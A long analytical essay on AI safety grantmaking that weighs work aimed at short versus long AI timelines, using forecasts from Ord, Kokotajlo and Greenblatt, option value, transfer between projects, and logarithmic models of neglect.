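The hypothetical optimist has a fairly weak reason to favour 2045 over 2035. They think humans keep control in 85 per cent of medium-timeline worlds and 95 per cent of long-timeline ones, so a given improvement is worth only 12 per cent more at the later date, and a modest loss of influence would cancel that out. The pessimist has a stronger reason to wait, because they think humans keep control in only 15 per cent of medium-timeline worlds but 40 per cent of long-timeline ones. For the pessimist, trajectory work would be better done in 2045 unless it achieved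 less than about two-fifths as much then as in 2035.

Some people doubt that trajectory work makes sense for someone who thinks survival is unlikely. The formula allows it if the possible improvement is large enough. With a 1 per cent chance of survival, multiplying the value of the future by 100 would do as much good as making survival certain. *Focusing on Flourishing Even When Survival Is Unlikely* rejects this strategy, even if the best futures are hundreds of times better than middling ones. MacAskill's table gives another reason for caution. If the future in a 2027 world is already worth 0.044 of the best achievable one, the largest possible improvement is about 23-fold. A hundredfold improvement would be possible only if the omitted fifth factor were below about 0.23.

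### The assumptions about China and takeoff

The assumption about China drew the sharpest response in the comments. One reader could not see why the United States should be expected to lose its lead on longer timelines, and complained that such an important premise was barely explained. This is a little unfair, since the paper mentions chips and industrial production, but it gives little support for the size of the shift. Taylor puts China's chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage at 10 per cent in the 2027 case, 30 per cent in 2035 and 50 per cent in 2045. MacAskill puts China's chance of winning the race to AGI at 5, 20 and 50 per cent for the same years.

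Commenters in a separate debate about chip exports were also divided. One who works on export policy agreed that China could largely catch up in chipmaking after 2035 but thought this much less likely before then, which fits the 2045 case better than the 2035 one. Another doubted that Chinese investment would far exceed everyone else's, citing an industry forecast that China would spend $38 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, compared with about $70 billion for the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan together.

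Taylor's reasoning is detailed enough to test what happens if the reader is right. She gives China a 50 per cent chance of ending up with extreme concentration of power if it gains a decisive advantage. For the United States, she gives 22, 10 and 7 per cent at the three dates. Her chances of an American advantage are 85, 55 and 35 per cent, so the total risk of extreme concentration in 2035 is

0.30 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.10 = 20.5 per cent,

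which leaves the 80 per cent chance of avoiding it in her table. (The same sum for 2045 leaves about 73 per cent rather than her 75, a much smaller discrepancy than the one in her final product.)

If China's chance stayed at 10 per cent on every timeline and the United States gained whatever China lost, Taylor's estimated chance of avoiding extreme concentration would rise to about 88 per cent in 2035 and 90 per cent in 2045. With her other estimates unchanged, the value of the future would be 0.21 for 2027, 0.30 for 2035 and 0.19 for 2045, so 2045 would still be last. But Taylor also cites Chinese dominance as one reason for her low estimate of good enough values in 2045. If that estimate rose to its 2035 level, the 2045 future would be worth 0.22, slightly more than the 2027 one. If her estimate for reflection and aggregation also rose to its 2035 level, 2035 and 2045 would be practically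 tied at 0.30.

So a lasting American lead would weaken the case for early dates. Choosing 2027 over 2035 would require 43 per cent more risk reduction instead of about 30 per cent more, and most of the penalty on 2045 could disappear. MacAskill also allows for a possibility in China's favour. If AI can produce ideas so persuasive that free societies can't resist them, a state that controls information might protect people's ability to reflect. He credits this argument to Taylor, and neither says how much weight to give it.

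The link between long timelines and slow takeoff can also be disputed. In another discussion of timelines, a commenter argued that later takeoffs are more likely to be fast, because more computing power will be available by then and a long delay makes it more likely that a new insight finally produces the advance. Developers could apply that insight at once to all the hardware they had accumulated, with few small accidents beforehand as warning. Taylor and MacAskill's reasoning is stronger if AI is late because each improvement is difficult and expensive, while the commenter's is stronger if progress stalls for years until somebody finds a better method. A funder who thinks a stall followed by a breakthrough is likely should expect less extra warning from long timelines, and should lower their estimates of both the chance of avoiding takeover and the value of the future on those timelines.

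Forethought acknowledges that its estimates could easily change. Before doing the calculation, its researchers thought a future without takeover would probably be best on longer timelines, because a world that automates AI research in 2027 seemed so chaotic. The calculation made them doubt this, largely because they had underrated China's growing influence. They add that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could easily have led them to rank the 2027 future highest. In that case the break-even rule would favour early dates even for someone who could remove no more risk in 2027 than in 2035. They consider the two products more important than the numbers, and a funder can put different numbers into them.

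## Whether work for later dates can wait, and whether work for early dates carries over

Forethought's break-even rule treats the choice between 2027 and 2035 as a one-time decision, but most funders make grants every year. A funder who spends two years on urgent projects can turn to slower ones if transformative AI has not arrived by January 2029, whereas one who spends those years on slow projects cannot go back and fund the urgent ones if it arrives in 2028. The value of being able to change course later, which economists call option value, is a reason to do the urgent work first.

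This argument requires only that slow work loses little by starting in 2029. Someone can accept it while thinking early arrival is unlikely, and without believing that effort does more good in early worlds.

Ord gave Wiblin an example in which waiting does have a downside. Some experts think a volcano near a town could erupt within a year, while others say ten years or more. A year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan at once. But if the mayor does nothing else and the volcano doesn't erupt for a decade, the town will have wasted time it could have used to build the earthworks. A town can probably do both, but the choice is harder in AI safety, where the same few grantmakers and experienced researchers would have to do both the urgent and the slow work.

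The option-value argument also sets no point at which a funder should stop waiting. On Ord's forecast, transformative AI has about a 10 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. If it doesn't, the chance that it arrives in the next two and a quarter years is about 11 per cent. A funder who postponed slow work in 2026 because of the first figure would have slightly more reason to postpone it again in 2029, and could keep postponing it well into the 2030s. More information may not help, since Ord argues in his essay for Forethought that the uncertainty will probably last until events are upon us.

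### What a delay costs

Ord set out most of the relevant considerations in July 2014, in an essay for the Global Priorities Project, an effective altruist research group. One of them, which he calls nearsightedness, favours waiting, because the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone might spend a decade making one kind of AI safer and then learn that the danger came from something else, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done too early has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

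Ord's reasons for starting early mostly apply to other kinds of work. A field heading in the wrong direction gains more by correcting its course sooner. A person who learns a lasting skill early has longer to use it. Some early work also leads other people to do more work later. Ord guessed that an hour of movement building could produce a hundred hours of later work, though he warned that growing too fast can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

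Ord was least sure about serial depth, which means that people must finish each stage before starting the next, as with the storeys of a skyscraper. Extra staff can't speed this up much. But the business examples he knew of took a couple of years at most, and he couldn't say how far ahead a research programme would have to begin.

When Ord wrote this, experts surveyed had given a median date of 2040 for an even chance of roughly human-level AI. He therefore recommended spending the next decade mostly on building people, money and influence, and doing more of the specific research in later decades. By the same reasoning, the field should now do direct work if timelines are short, because it is already late, but if timelines are long it is still early enough to train people and build institutions first and leave most of the detailed research until later. Ord allowed exceptions for early research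 that shows whether a risk is real or gives the subject enough academic standing to attract others.

To see how much a delay matters, suppose a funder can pay for one project now, in October 2026, and another in January 2029. One is urgent and does good only if AI arrives before 2029. The other is slow, and funding it second delays its start by two and a quarter years.

Some slow projects are useless until they are finished. A five-year project would finish in late 2031 if it started now and in early 2034 if it started second, so the delay matters only if transformative AI arrives between those dates. The slow project should go first if

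chance of arrival between the two finishing dates × good done by the slow project > chance of arrival before 2029 × good done by the urgent project.

On Ord's forecast both chances are about 10 per cent, so the funder should start with whichever project would do more good if it were ready in time. On Kokotajlo's January forecast, which is for top-expert AI, the chances are about 14 and 28 per cent, so the slow project would have to do twice as much good as the urgent one to be worth starting first.

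Delaying a project that grows by compounding loses something in every world where AI arrives later. If a group grows by 10 to 25 per cent a year, the range Forethought uses for the effective altruism movement's past growth, starting two and a quarter years late leaves it 19 to 40 per cent smaller at any later date. The late starter catches up only when there are no more people to recruit.

Work can therefore wait if starting it in 2029 would produce nearly the same result by the time anyone needs it. It should start now if waiting would lose more value than the urgent work is expected to gain, or if the opportunity will be gone by 2029. The table applies this rule to a two-year study of how to align the AI systems of the late 2030s, a book that takes five years to have an effect, and a community of AI safety researchers in China. The figures for the community are based on the assumptions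 that it is useful only after 2036 and that its value is proportional to its size. The last two columns show how much good each project must do if it is ready in time, as a multiple of the good that the urgent project does if AI arrives before 2029.

| Project | What a start in 2029 would lose | Good needed to go first, Ord's forecast | Good needed to go first, Kokotajlo's January forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
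| Study of late-2030s systems | Nothing, and researchers would know more about what to study | should wait | should wait |
| Book | All its value if AI arrives between late 2031 and early 2034 | about 1 | about 2 |
| Research community in China | 19–40% of its value if AI arrives after 2036 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 3 to 6 |

Serial depth is a weaker reason to start early than growth, at least on Ord's forecast. A ten-year project that starts in 2029 instead of now loses only about a tenth of its expected value, because transformative AI has a 55 per cent chance of arriving after the earlier finishing date and a 5 per cent chance of arriving between the two finishing dates. Growth matters much less on Kokotajlo's forecast, where the chance of arrival after 2036 is only 24 per cent.

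The figures change if the opportunity won't last. Suppose a Chinese university offers to host a safety institute this winter and won't repeat the offer. Waiting would then mean losing the whole project. On Ord's forecast, the institute would need to do only about a fifth as much good as the urgent project to take priority, and on Kokotajlo's about 1.2 times as much.

### Ord's slow projects

Ord's essay for Forethought lists other work that takes years to produce results, including foundational research, a major change of career and rising through the ranks of a government. He thinks most of these options look poor if one counts only the next three years of impact, but that some do a great deal of good over ten. One of his examples is Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill founded in 2009 to encourage other people to give away much of their future income, as Ord, then a student, had already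 decided to do. More than 10,000 people have since joined, and Ord estimates that they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone.

Another of his examples is AI governance, the field Dafoe set out to found. Many governments now seek its specialists. A third is *The Precipice*, Ord's 2020 book about threats to humanity's survival. He hesitated to write it because he feared AGI might be too close. He now thinks it is one of the best things he has done, since many people who work on those threats tell him it inspired them.

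All of these projects succeeded, and Ord could describe them in 2026 only because AI had not arrived first. The essay has no examples of organisations that failed to grow or books that nobody read. So the examples show how much a slow project can achieve, but they are weak evidence of how often one does.

Ord had the same worry that a prospective author has today. For some years after *The Precipice* came out, he thought there was no time to write another book. He has since changed his mind. He reckons that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, because the author has to plan it, win a contract and write it, the publisher needs time to release it, and readers need a year or more to act on it. He sees a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives within those five years, so the book keeps 80 per cent of the value he would have expected if he had ignored AI timelines.

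Greenblatt puts the chance of full automation of AI research within five years at 50 per cent, which would leave the book with only half its value. But that milestone may come earlier than Ord's, which is transformative AI. If transformative AI followed a year later, the chance of it within five years would be about 40 per cent, and the book would keep 60 per cent of its value.

The calculation leaves out what the author could have done for early worlds instead. The table compares the book with a quick project that is useful whenever AI arrives. The last two columns show how much good the book must do, if it is in time, to match the project. Each figure is a multiple of the good the project does when AI arrives later. The final column uses the leverage of six from the earlier invented example, so the project does six times as much good if AI arrives within five years as it does if AI arrives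 later.

| Forecast | Chance the book is too late | Value the book keeps | Good needed, equal leverage | Good needed, sixfold early leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 20% | 80% | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Greenblatt, with transformative AI a year after automation | 40% | 60% | 1.7 | 5 |
| Greenblatt, automation of AI research | 50% | 50% | 2 | 7 |

Ord thinks a person's best option is often several times better than the next best. If so, most good books would meet the threshold in the equal-leverage column, but many would not meet the one for sixfold leverage. He guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. He adds that neglect can make direct work more valuable now than later, which sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late.

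Ord's other reason for taking slow work seriously is that a late-arrival world will be very different from today's. In March 2017, nine years before his essay, nobody had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Since then, there has been a pandemic, and Russia has launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By 2035, he suggests, China may have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its largest source of chips. Some projects that would be pointless in a short-timeline world could therefore become important. Ord told Wiblin that nobody should try to build a European alternative to the American AI companies if only two years remain, but that with ten years it could be the most important thing to do. In his essay, he advises people who take long timelines seriously to be less keen on approaches tailored to the present and to spend less time on daily news about which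 company is ahead.

### How much carries over

The comparison of urgent and slow projects assumed that the urgent one does nothing if AI arrives late. But Greenblatt expects work that explicitly focuses on short timelines to transfer fairly well to longer ones in most areas, usually without doing much harm there. He thinks work aimed at long timelines transfers less well to short ones.

High transfer can justify a focus on early dates even without higher leverage. Let *p* be the chance of a short-timeline world, *L* the leverage there compared with later worlds, and *t* the share of its value that early-aimed work keeps if AI arrives later. If late-aimed work is useless in short-timeline worlds, one more unit of early-aimed work is the better choice when

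*pL* + (1 − *p*)*t* > 1 − *p*

With equal leverage, early-aimed work is better only if *t* exceeds 61 per cent on Kokotajlo's January forecast, or 89 per cent on Ord's. If leverage in short-timeline worlds is three times as high, the threshold on Ord's forecast falls to 67 per cent. On Kokotajlo's forecast, early-aimed work would then be better even if it were worthless later.

Greenblatt gave no examples, and *t* must vary widely between projects. The plan described earlier, which depends on one company's lead and one training method, would probably be useless after nine years. An engineer who spends two years testing safeguards at an AI company takes most of that skill to the next job. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord made a similar point about money, political influence and people willing to speak up for the cause, which are useful for whatever turns out to matter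 most. Greenblatt's claim is therefore much more believable for training and general methods than for plans built around particular companies.

Short-timeline work can also do harm if timelines turn out to be longer. A reader who replied to Greenblatt was sceptical that this harm is small, saying that Anthropic and others have argued that because AI could come soon, they should get to the front of the field and make it safe, and have then pushed the front forward. Another reader thought this irrelevant to Greenblatt's advice, because AI companies exist to build AGI and no single employee can change that. A third answered that people still choose to work for those companies or to fund them.

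Ord's forecast, combined with the hypothetical optimist's takeover risks of 40, 15 and 5 per cent in the three kinds of world, gives a total risk of 12 per cent. By a rough calculation, the total would rise to about 13.4 per cent if racing brought every arrival date forward by a year. Few safety projects could offset that increase. But nobody knows how far one more company brings the dates forward, and rivals might have made the same advances a few months later. The objection applies mainly to people who build or fund the most capable systems, and seldom to grants for testing safeguards.

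Some people think research aimed at long timelines would be more useful in short ones than Greenblatt allows. In *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nesov defends work that human researchers could not make practical for decades, such as decision theory and the mathematical theory of agents. If AI systems start doing alignment research soon, people will have to tell them what to work on. If they have a half-finished theory to hand over, they can rely less on the AI's own judgement. Nesov therefore thinks such research can be worth doing even for someone who gives long timelines almost no probability.

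Charbel-Raphaël, replying to Nesov, agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing, but thought short timelines make such research about a tenth as useful. He argued that if only months or a few years remain, deep theory takes time from policy work and from making today's models safer. He also doubted that current theory is heading in the right direction. If it isn't, giving it to AI researchers could entrench a mistake, and they might do better with a little good guidance on methods and on how to check results. He suspected motivated reasoning too, because theorists naturally want to believe that their work still matters.

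If Charbel-Raphaël's factor of ten is right, people who fund theory should do so mainly because AI may arrive late. On Kokotajlo's January forecast, the chance of handing the work to AI before 2029 adds only about 4 per cent to the expected value of theory if leverage is equal at all dates, and 23 per cent if leverage is six times as high in short-timeline worlds. The field as a whole also gives up little other work, since only about ten people were working on this kind of theory in 2025. The lost work would be a more serious objection if Nesov's argument persuaded several hundred others to join them.

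The handover may also fail for practical reasons. In the discussion of *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, one participant pointed out that somebody has to choose which research the AI systems pursue, and that a company's systems may never work on a theory its leaders don't respect. Another replied that outside researchers could use publicly available models instead, as they do now. The first participant expected companies that had automated their research to keep far more computing power than they sold, which would leave outsiders too far behind. Both agreed that people should prepare for the handover, whether by winning respect inside the companies or by learning to direct AI researchers. Several others doubted that anyone could trust the AI.

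The prospect of a handover can also be a reason to put some work off. The same participant noted that if AI will make engineering take much less effort, researchers can leave projects that need a lot of it until then. But work that takes years even with AI's help can't be put off in the same way. One commenter compared alignment with research on ageing, where AI might analyse the data quickly but somebody first has to follow the same people for years. Building trust between American and Chinese safety researchers is probably similar, since even a very capable AI can't replace ten years of meetings.

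### If the predicted year passes quietly

Public warnings about short timelines also affect worlds where timelines turn out to be long. Many people took *AI 2027* as a firm prediction, and Ord expects some of them to dismiss the field if 2027 ends without incident. He thinks most people understand a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining".

If forecasts of transformative AI by 2027 prove wrong, the damage to safety organisations might be limited, provided AI is by then plainly much more powerful than it is today. The damage could be worse if such AI still hasn't arrived by 2030. Ord told Wiblin that AI companies cannot keep increasing their computing power at the recent rate, partly because new chip factories take years to build. If progress slowed and AI shares fell, safety organisations could lose credibility and donations in the same year, just when they needed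 to persuade governments to use the extra time.

People who believe they have only two years may also exhaust themselves. A researcher who does 30 per cent more work than usual for two years, then burns out and leaves the field, completes 2.6 years' worth of normal work whether AI arrives then or later. A colleague who works at a normal pace completes 2 years' worth if AI arrives after two years, and 10 if it arrives after ten. Even if the chance of the early arrival were 50 per cent, the faster pace would be worthwhile only if work in the early world had more than 12 times the leverage of work in the late one.

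Nobody can correct the mistake of warning too late. If transformative AI arrives in 2028 and governments first hear a serious warning that spring, they will have time only for the crudest responses. Ord compares a minister who ignores the possibility of early arrival to a mayor who carries on as before after hearing that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year.

A confident public prediction of arrival before 2029 would have some benefit if it came true and would harm the field's reputation if it didn't. On Kokotajlo's January forecast, the benefit would have to be more than 2.6 times the harm to justify the prediction, and on Ord's, more than nine times. A warning that states the uncertainty does less harm if nothing happens by then, so a smaller benefit would justify it.

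Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the Forethought essay argued about how to word such a warning. One wished *AI 2027* had used a year towards the end of the plausible range, so that the story would stay relevant for longer. Another said someone might reply that a leader in AI ought to warn people about a serious danger that could come much sooner than they expect, even if it probably won't. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. Someone else proposed giving three dates, such as those by which arrival has a 25, 50 and 75 per cent chance, but the first reader thought this would confuse over 90 per cent of the people he knew.

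Ord's sentence is probably the best of these for most audiences, because it justifies preparing now and would still be true at the start of 2031 if nothing had happened. It resembles how people in AI safety used to talk. One participant in the discussion of *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* wanted more of the attitude common before ChatGPT, when people were more comfortable stressing their uncertainty while still defending AI safety work as a good bet.

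## Whether neglect makes work for later dates more valuable

Some work aimed at a late arrival of advanced AI can wait until 2029 or later, but someone will have to do it then. Critics and defenders of the field's current balance both appeal to neglect, but they measure it differently.

The critics measure neglect by how little current work is aimed at a given arrival date. The defenders count all the work that people will have done by that date, including work nobody has begun. Late arrival can easily be more neglected than early arrival by the critics' measure and less neglected by the defenders'.

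### The complaint about present effort

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an alignment researcher, called in 2023 for more work that would help if AGI were 20 or 50 years away, partly because such work was neglected. He also thought AGI was unlikely to arrive soon, giving it a 3 to 10 per cent chance in the next 10 to 15 years and a median date of about 2075. If it came within five years, he thought nobody would solve alignment in time and everyone would die.

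His argument about neglect also holds for people who expect AI much sooner. Suppose twenty funders all believe, correctly, that AI will probably arrive within ten years, and each ranks the same list of projects and funds the top few. A project that would help in thirty years but not in ten then gets nothing, even if the best division of the money would have given it a tenth. The funders can be right about timelines and about every project and still divide the money badly, because none of them checked what the others were funding.

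Benson-Tilsen thought this gap sustains itself, because people don't propose slow projects they don't expect to get funded, and funders don't mind the lack of proposals because they see no good ones. If he is right, funders can't use the number of applications to judge how much slow work people would be willing to do. He suggested, among other projects, enhancing human intelligence so that more capable people could work on alignment.

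In January 2026, Ord complained in Tremlett's thread that the field does too little for the half of cases after the median date. This complaint was also about present effort. His motion reached the final ten, but when readers voted in *Vote on our next debate week (CLOSED)* (Tremlett, 2026), it got 20 points and the leading motion got 59.

If AI arrives after the median date, people will have had longer to prepare for it, so the 50% probability of a later arrival doesn't by itself justify spending half of today's effort on those cases.

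### The reply about future effort

The defenders' argument predates the present dispute. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) suggested that people might be investing too little in scenarios where AI comes soon, even though these were relatively unlikely. He expected scenarios where it comes later to receive perhaps "many times as much work", because there would be more years to do the work and a richer world to fund it.

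Cotton-Barratt argued that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, returns diminish, so each extra unit of effort is less valuable the more total effort there is. If a problem is as likely to take 100 to 200 researcher-years as 1,000 to 2,000, going from 100 to 200 adds as much to the chance of success as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Each researcher-year therefore does ten times as much good at the lower level. The chance of success then rises with the logarithm of total effort, and the value of one more unit is proportional to one divided by that total.

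He built two simple models on this and asked a few colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to guess the inputs. "Soon" meant within 20 years, and "later" meant in the 50 years after that.

| Input | Median guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of soon ÷ probability of later | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work to soon ÷ its relevance to later | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total effort by arrival, later ÷ soon | 10 | 1.4–30 |
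| Effort so far, later ÷ soon | 3 | 1–10 |

The first model assumes that work done today has no influence on how much work other people do later. An extra unit of work for soon is then worth

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

times as much as one for later. The second model assumes that effort grows exponentially and that today's work feeds the growth, so that a 1 per cent increase in everything done so far is still a 1 per cent increase when AI arrives. Future effort then cancels out, and only effort so far matters:

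0.22 × 3 = 0.66,

which makes work for later about 1.5 times as valuable as work for soon.

The 2015 paper already used both meanings of neglect, and they gave opposite answers. Cotton-Barratt thought both models were unrealistic, expected the truth to lie between them, and took the results as weak support for more work on early arrival. The guesses about total effort also vary too much to settle the question. The lowest guess is that total effort for later arrival would be only 1.4 times as large. If that were right, the first model would also favour later work, by a factor of about 2.2.

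His conclusion doesn't apply neatly to the present dispute. By "soon" he meant within twenty years of 2015, or by 2035, which covers nearly all of what are now called short- and medium-timeline worlds. Critics now want more grants aimed at dates like 2033, which he would have counted as work for early arrival.

A later exchange shows how the two meanings get confused. In September 2022 an assistant professor at Cambridge wrote that short-timeline worlds might be hopeless anyway, and might be less neglected because so many people were planning for them. A commenter on LessWrong thought they were more neglected, because if the community kept growing at its current pace, a world where AI took 20 years might see almost 1,000 times as much total effort as one where it took five. The professor was talking about current effort, while the commenter was talking about all the effort made before AI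 arrives.

The commenter guessed that, overall, work loses about nine-tenths of its value for each decade its impact is delayed. That guess combined a twentyfold penalty for neglect with a partly offsetting factor of two, because later worlds may be more tractable. Another reader would have guessed a threefold to fivefold penalty.

A tenfold penalty per decade makes work for 2028 worth five times as much as work for 2035 and 50 times as much as work for 2045, before allowing for how likely each date is. On Ord's forecast, medium-timeline worlds are 3.5 times as likely as short-timeline ones, so the fivefold penalty still favours work for 2028 over work for 2035. The other reader's figures reduce that penalty to between 2.2 and 3.1, which favours work for 2035. On Kokotajlo's January forecast, medium-timeline worlds are only 1.7 times as likely as short-timeline ones, so work for 2028 is worth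 more under either set of figures.

To increase twentyfold in a decade, effort would have to grow by about 35 per cent a year, slightly slower than the field's staff has grown since 2022. The twentyfold figure is therefore believable to someone who expects the recent boom to last ten years, but high for anyone who expects it to fade.

Ord seems to accept part of this argument. In his August interview with Wiblin, he agreed that work for short timelines is more neglected, though he still wanted a balanced portfolio. This is consistent with his seemingly opposite complaint in January if in August he meant the effort made by the time AI arrives.

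### A model with both kinds of neglect

To compare the two measures, suppose an invented case with only two possible worlds, where effort aimed at one does nothing for the other. The early world has a 40 per cent chance and has received 70 units of effort, while the late world has a 60 per cent chance and has received 30. If returns are logarithmic and the worlds are otherwise alike, the value of one more unit of effort on a world is that world's probability divided by the effort it has already received.

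If only present effort counts, an extra unit of work is worth 0.6 ÷ 30 = 0.020 in the late world and 0.4 ÷ 70 = 0.0057 in the early one. Late work is then 3.5 times as valuable, as the critics would expect.

Now suppose other people will add 270 units to the late world before AI arrives there. An extra unit of late work is then worth 0.6 ÷ 300 = 0.002, and early work is 2.9 times as valuable.

The first calculation assumes that later workers can't replace any of the work that people could do today. The second assumes that they can replace all of it. Let *f* be the fraction of future effort that substitutes for present work. The two kinds of work are equally valuable when

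0.6 ÷ (30 + 270*f*) = 0.4 ÷ 70,

which gives *f* ≈ 0.28.

| Share of future effort that replaces present work | Effective effort in the late world | More valuable at the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | Late work, 3.5 times |
| 10% | 57 | Late work, 1.8 times |
| 28% | 105 | Equal |
| 50% | 165 | Early work, 1.6 times |
| 100% | 300 | Early work, 2.9 times |

In this example, someone who thinks later workers could replace half of what people might do today should favour early work, but with the same other beliefs they should favour late work if they think the share is a tenth.

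The break-even point depends on the forecast. If everything after 2028 counts as late, Kokotajlo's January forecast gives the early world a probability of 28 per cent, and the break-even point rises to 56 per cent. On Ord's forecast there is no break-even point, because late work would be about twice as valuable even if later workers could replace everything. Someone who shares his forecast would therefore need more than the 270 future units, or a leverage argument as well, to justify favouring early arrival.

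The example understates the relative value of late work in one respect, because people will keep preparing for early arrival until it happens. If they added another 70 units before 2029, later workers would have to replace 67 per cent of present work on late arrival, rather than 28 per cent, for early work to be equally valuable.

The future effort may also never come, because donors could lose their money in a crash or the movement could fall apart. Cotton-Barratt notes that the right quantity to average is one divided by total effort, which gives a lot of weight to the cases where total effort is small. If later workers could replace everything, a 21 per cent chance that none of the 270 units arrives would be enough to make late work as valuable as early work. A defender who relies on a large future field therefore has to be fairly confident that it will exist.

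The case for focusing on short timelines is stronger if the resulting work is still useful when AI arrives late. If that work keeps 43 per cent of its value in the late world, it is as valuable overall as work aimed at late arrival, even when we count only present effort. It then does some good in both worlds, so the late world is less neglected than it looks.

### How far later workers can replace present ones

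Nobody seems to have measured *f*, and it must differ a great deal between kinds of work. The field's recent growth is the best evidence that *f* could be high, or at least that many people will be available to do the replacing. In the example, effort on the late world grows tenfold, from 30 units to 300. If total effort kept growing by 40 per cent a year, roughly the recent rate for staff, that would take about seven years. It would take ten years at 25 per cent and 24 years at 10 per cent.

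People who aren't interested in long timelines today could still do the work for later dates. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2034, anyone then working on the newest systems will be doing what now counts as work for later dates.

Later researchers will also know better which problems they face. For detailed studies of particular systems, one unit of effort in 2034 may replace several units from 2026, so *f* can exceed 100 per cent. If present research on such systems has only a tenth of the value of the same research done later, as Ord once thought quite plausible, the 270 future units would count as 2,700, and early work in the example would be about 26 times as valuable. Neglect is therefore a very poor reason to start that kind of study now.

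Training is harder to replace at short notice, because newcomers take years to become independent researchers. Someone recruited in 2030 could be leading a project by 2037 but would be of little use in 2032. The critics' argument about neglect is therefore stronger, at least for training, if AI arrives in the early 2030s than if it arrives in 2045, which leaves time to train several more generations of researchers. A funder who sees the dispute as a choice between 2028 and 2045 can easily overlook the early 2030s.

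The critics' argument is strongest for new fields. Most of today's AI governance specialists couldn't have replaced the field's founders, because without the founders they wouldn't have been working on the problem. Likewise, some of the 270 future units will exist only if somebody first recruits the people and builds the organisations.

Cotton-Barratt's second model covers this situation. Applied to the invented example, it gives late work the same advantage of 3.5, because it divides by the effort made so far and leaves out effort still to come. Current neglect is therefore the right measure both when later workers can't do what people could do today and when today's work makes later effort grow in proportion. The LessWrong commenter similarly conceded that very effective field building could probably overcome the penalty in some cases.

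Few projects raise all future effort by the same proportion, and growth eventually slows as a field runs out of people to recruit. A new institute in a country with no safety researchers might come close to doing so for a while, but a paper read by a few dozen specialists in Berkeley probably wouldn't.

The value of a grant for later dates also depends on how other funders react. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models a single funder who controls all of the community's money for AI risk and decides how much to spend each year on research and on influence. That funder can plan the later spending, but a real funder controls only part of the money and has to guess what others will do. If a grant today convinces later donors that long timelines are already covered, they may give less, and the grant then adds less than its own size to total spending. It adds more than its size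 if it produces a good organisation that they want to support.

AI labor is the hardest replacement to predict. One participant in a discussion of alignment expected "wildly more cognitive labor and effort" if humans stay in control and can put earlier AI systems to work on the problem. This would greatly strengthen the defenders' argument if it happened only in the late world, but it could also happen in the early world, in the last months before AI becomes uncontrollable. Suppose AI adds 1,000 units of fully substitutable work to each world, on top of the 270 that people add to the late one. The early world would then have 1,070 units in total and the late world 1,300. Late work would be about 1.2 times as valuable, mostly because the late world is more likely, and neglect would hardly matter any more.

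Short-timeline worlds would probably get less of this help, since a faster takeoff leaves less time to use it. In any world, some slow work, such as building trust between rival countries, would still need people.

A funder can roughly estimate *f* for a single grant by asking who else could do the work in 2030 and what they would lack. If a larger and better-informed team could do the same study in less time, the grant can wait. If whoever did the work in 2030 would lack a team that had already worked together for four years, most of the project's value depends on starting now.

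### When extra effort does not lose value

The argument so far assumes diminishing returns, and Cotton-Barratt warned that his models' results depended quite a bit on the assumption that returns are logarithmic. If returns were constant, so that the thousandth unit of work did as much good as the first, neglect would make no difference. In the example, an extra unit of late work would be 1.5 times as valuable as an extra unit of early work however many people were working on each, because the late world is 1.5 times as likely.

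Returns could also diminish more slowly than he assumed. If the value of an extra unit of effort were inversely proportional to the square root of total effort, late work would be 2.3 times as valuable as early work when only present effort counts, and early work would be 1.4 times as valuable as late work when all future effort counts. The break-even value of *f* would rise from 28 to 47 per cent. This would weaken both sides' arguments from neglect and make probability and leverage matter more.

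Some projects do no good below a minimum size. A critic of how effective altruists use neglect has pointed out that in some causes progress achieves little until somebody ties everything together at the end. Suppose each world in the example has one such project, which needs 100 units and has received all of that world's effort so far. The early project has 70 units and the late one has 30. A funder with 30 more units could finish the early project but would bring the late one only to 60, so the funder should choose the early project even though the late one is more neglected.

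If other people are going to add 270 units, the late project will reach 100 without the funder's help, and the funder should again choose the early one. But if the late project needs 310 units, other people will leave it ten short, and ten units from the funder will complete a project that would otherwise be useless. In this case, future effort makes a contribution to the late world more valuable, whereas under logarithmic returns it makes the contribution less valuable.

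These cases fit the logarithmic model better than they seem to. If nobody knows how difficult a problem is, nobody knows the minimum size of the project needed to solve it, and the logarithmic curve comes from giving equal probability to every order of magnitude that size might have. A funder who can narrow the range has reason to depart from the curve. The LessWrong commenter allowed for this and thought returns might increase if people knew almost exactly which order of magnitude of effort would solve alignment, or if the chance of success by default was far below 1 per cent.

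Hardly anyone can claim to know how much effort alignment needs, but a founder can more easily estimate how many senior staff, how much money and how many years it takes to get an institute or a training programme running. Before supporting such a project, a funder should find out whether the rest of the money and people are likely to come. An empty field is attractive if a small group can do something useful there alone, but a Chinese safety institute with money for two researchers, no host university and no other likely donor may achieve nothing, however few other people are working on the problem.

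## Setting a target allocation and comparing it with the present one

A funder who has estimates of probability, leverage and neglect still has to turn them into shares of a budget. In June 2026, Levin of Coefficient Giving published a short calculation that does this. He estimates when people will make the decisions that matter most, weights each period by how much good a given amount of work could do in it, and calls the result a DIAL ("decision importance, adjusted for leverage") distribution.

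### When the important decisions fall

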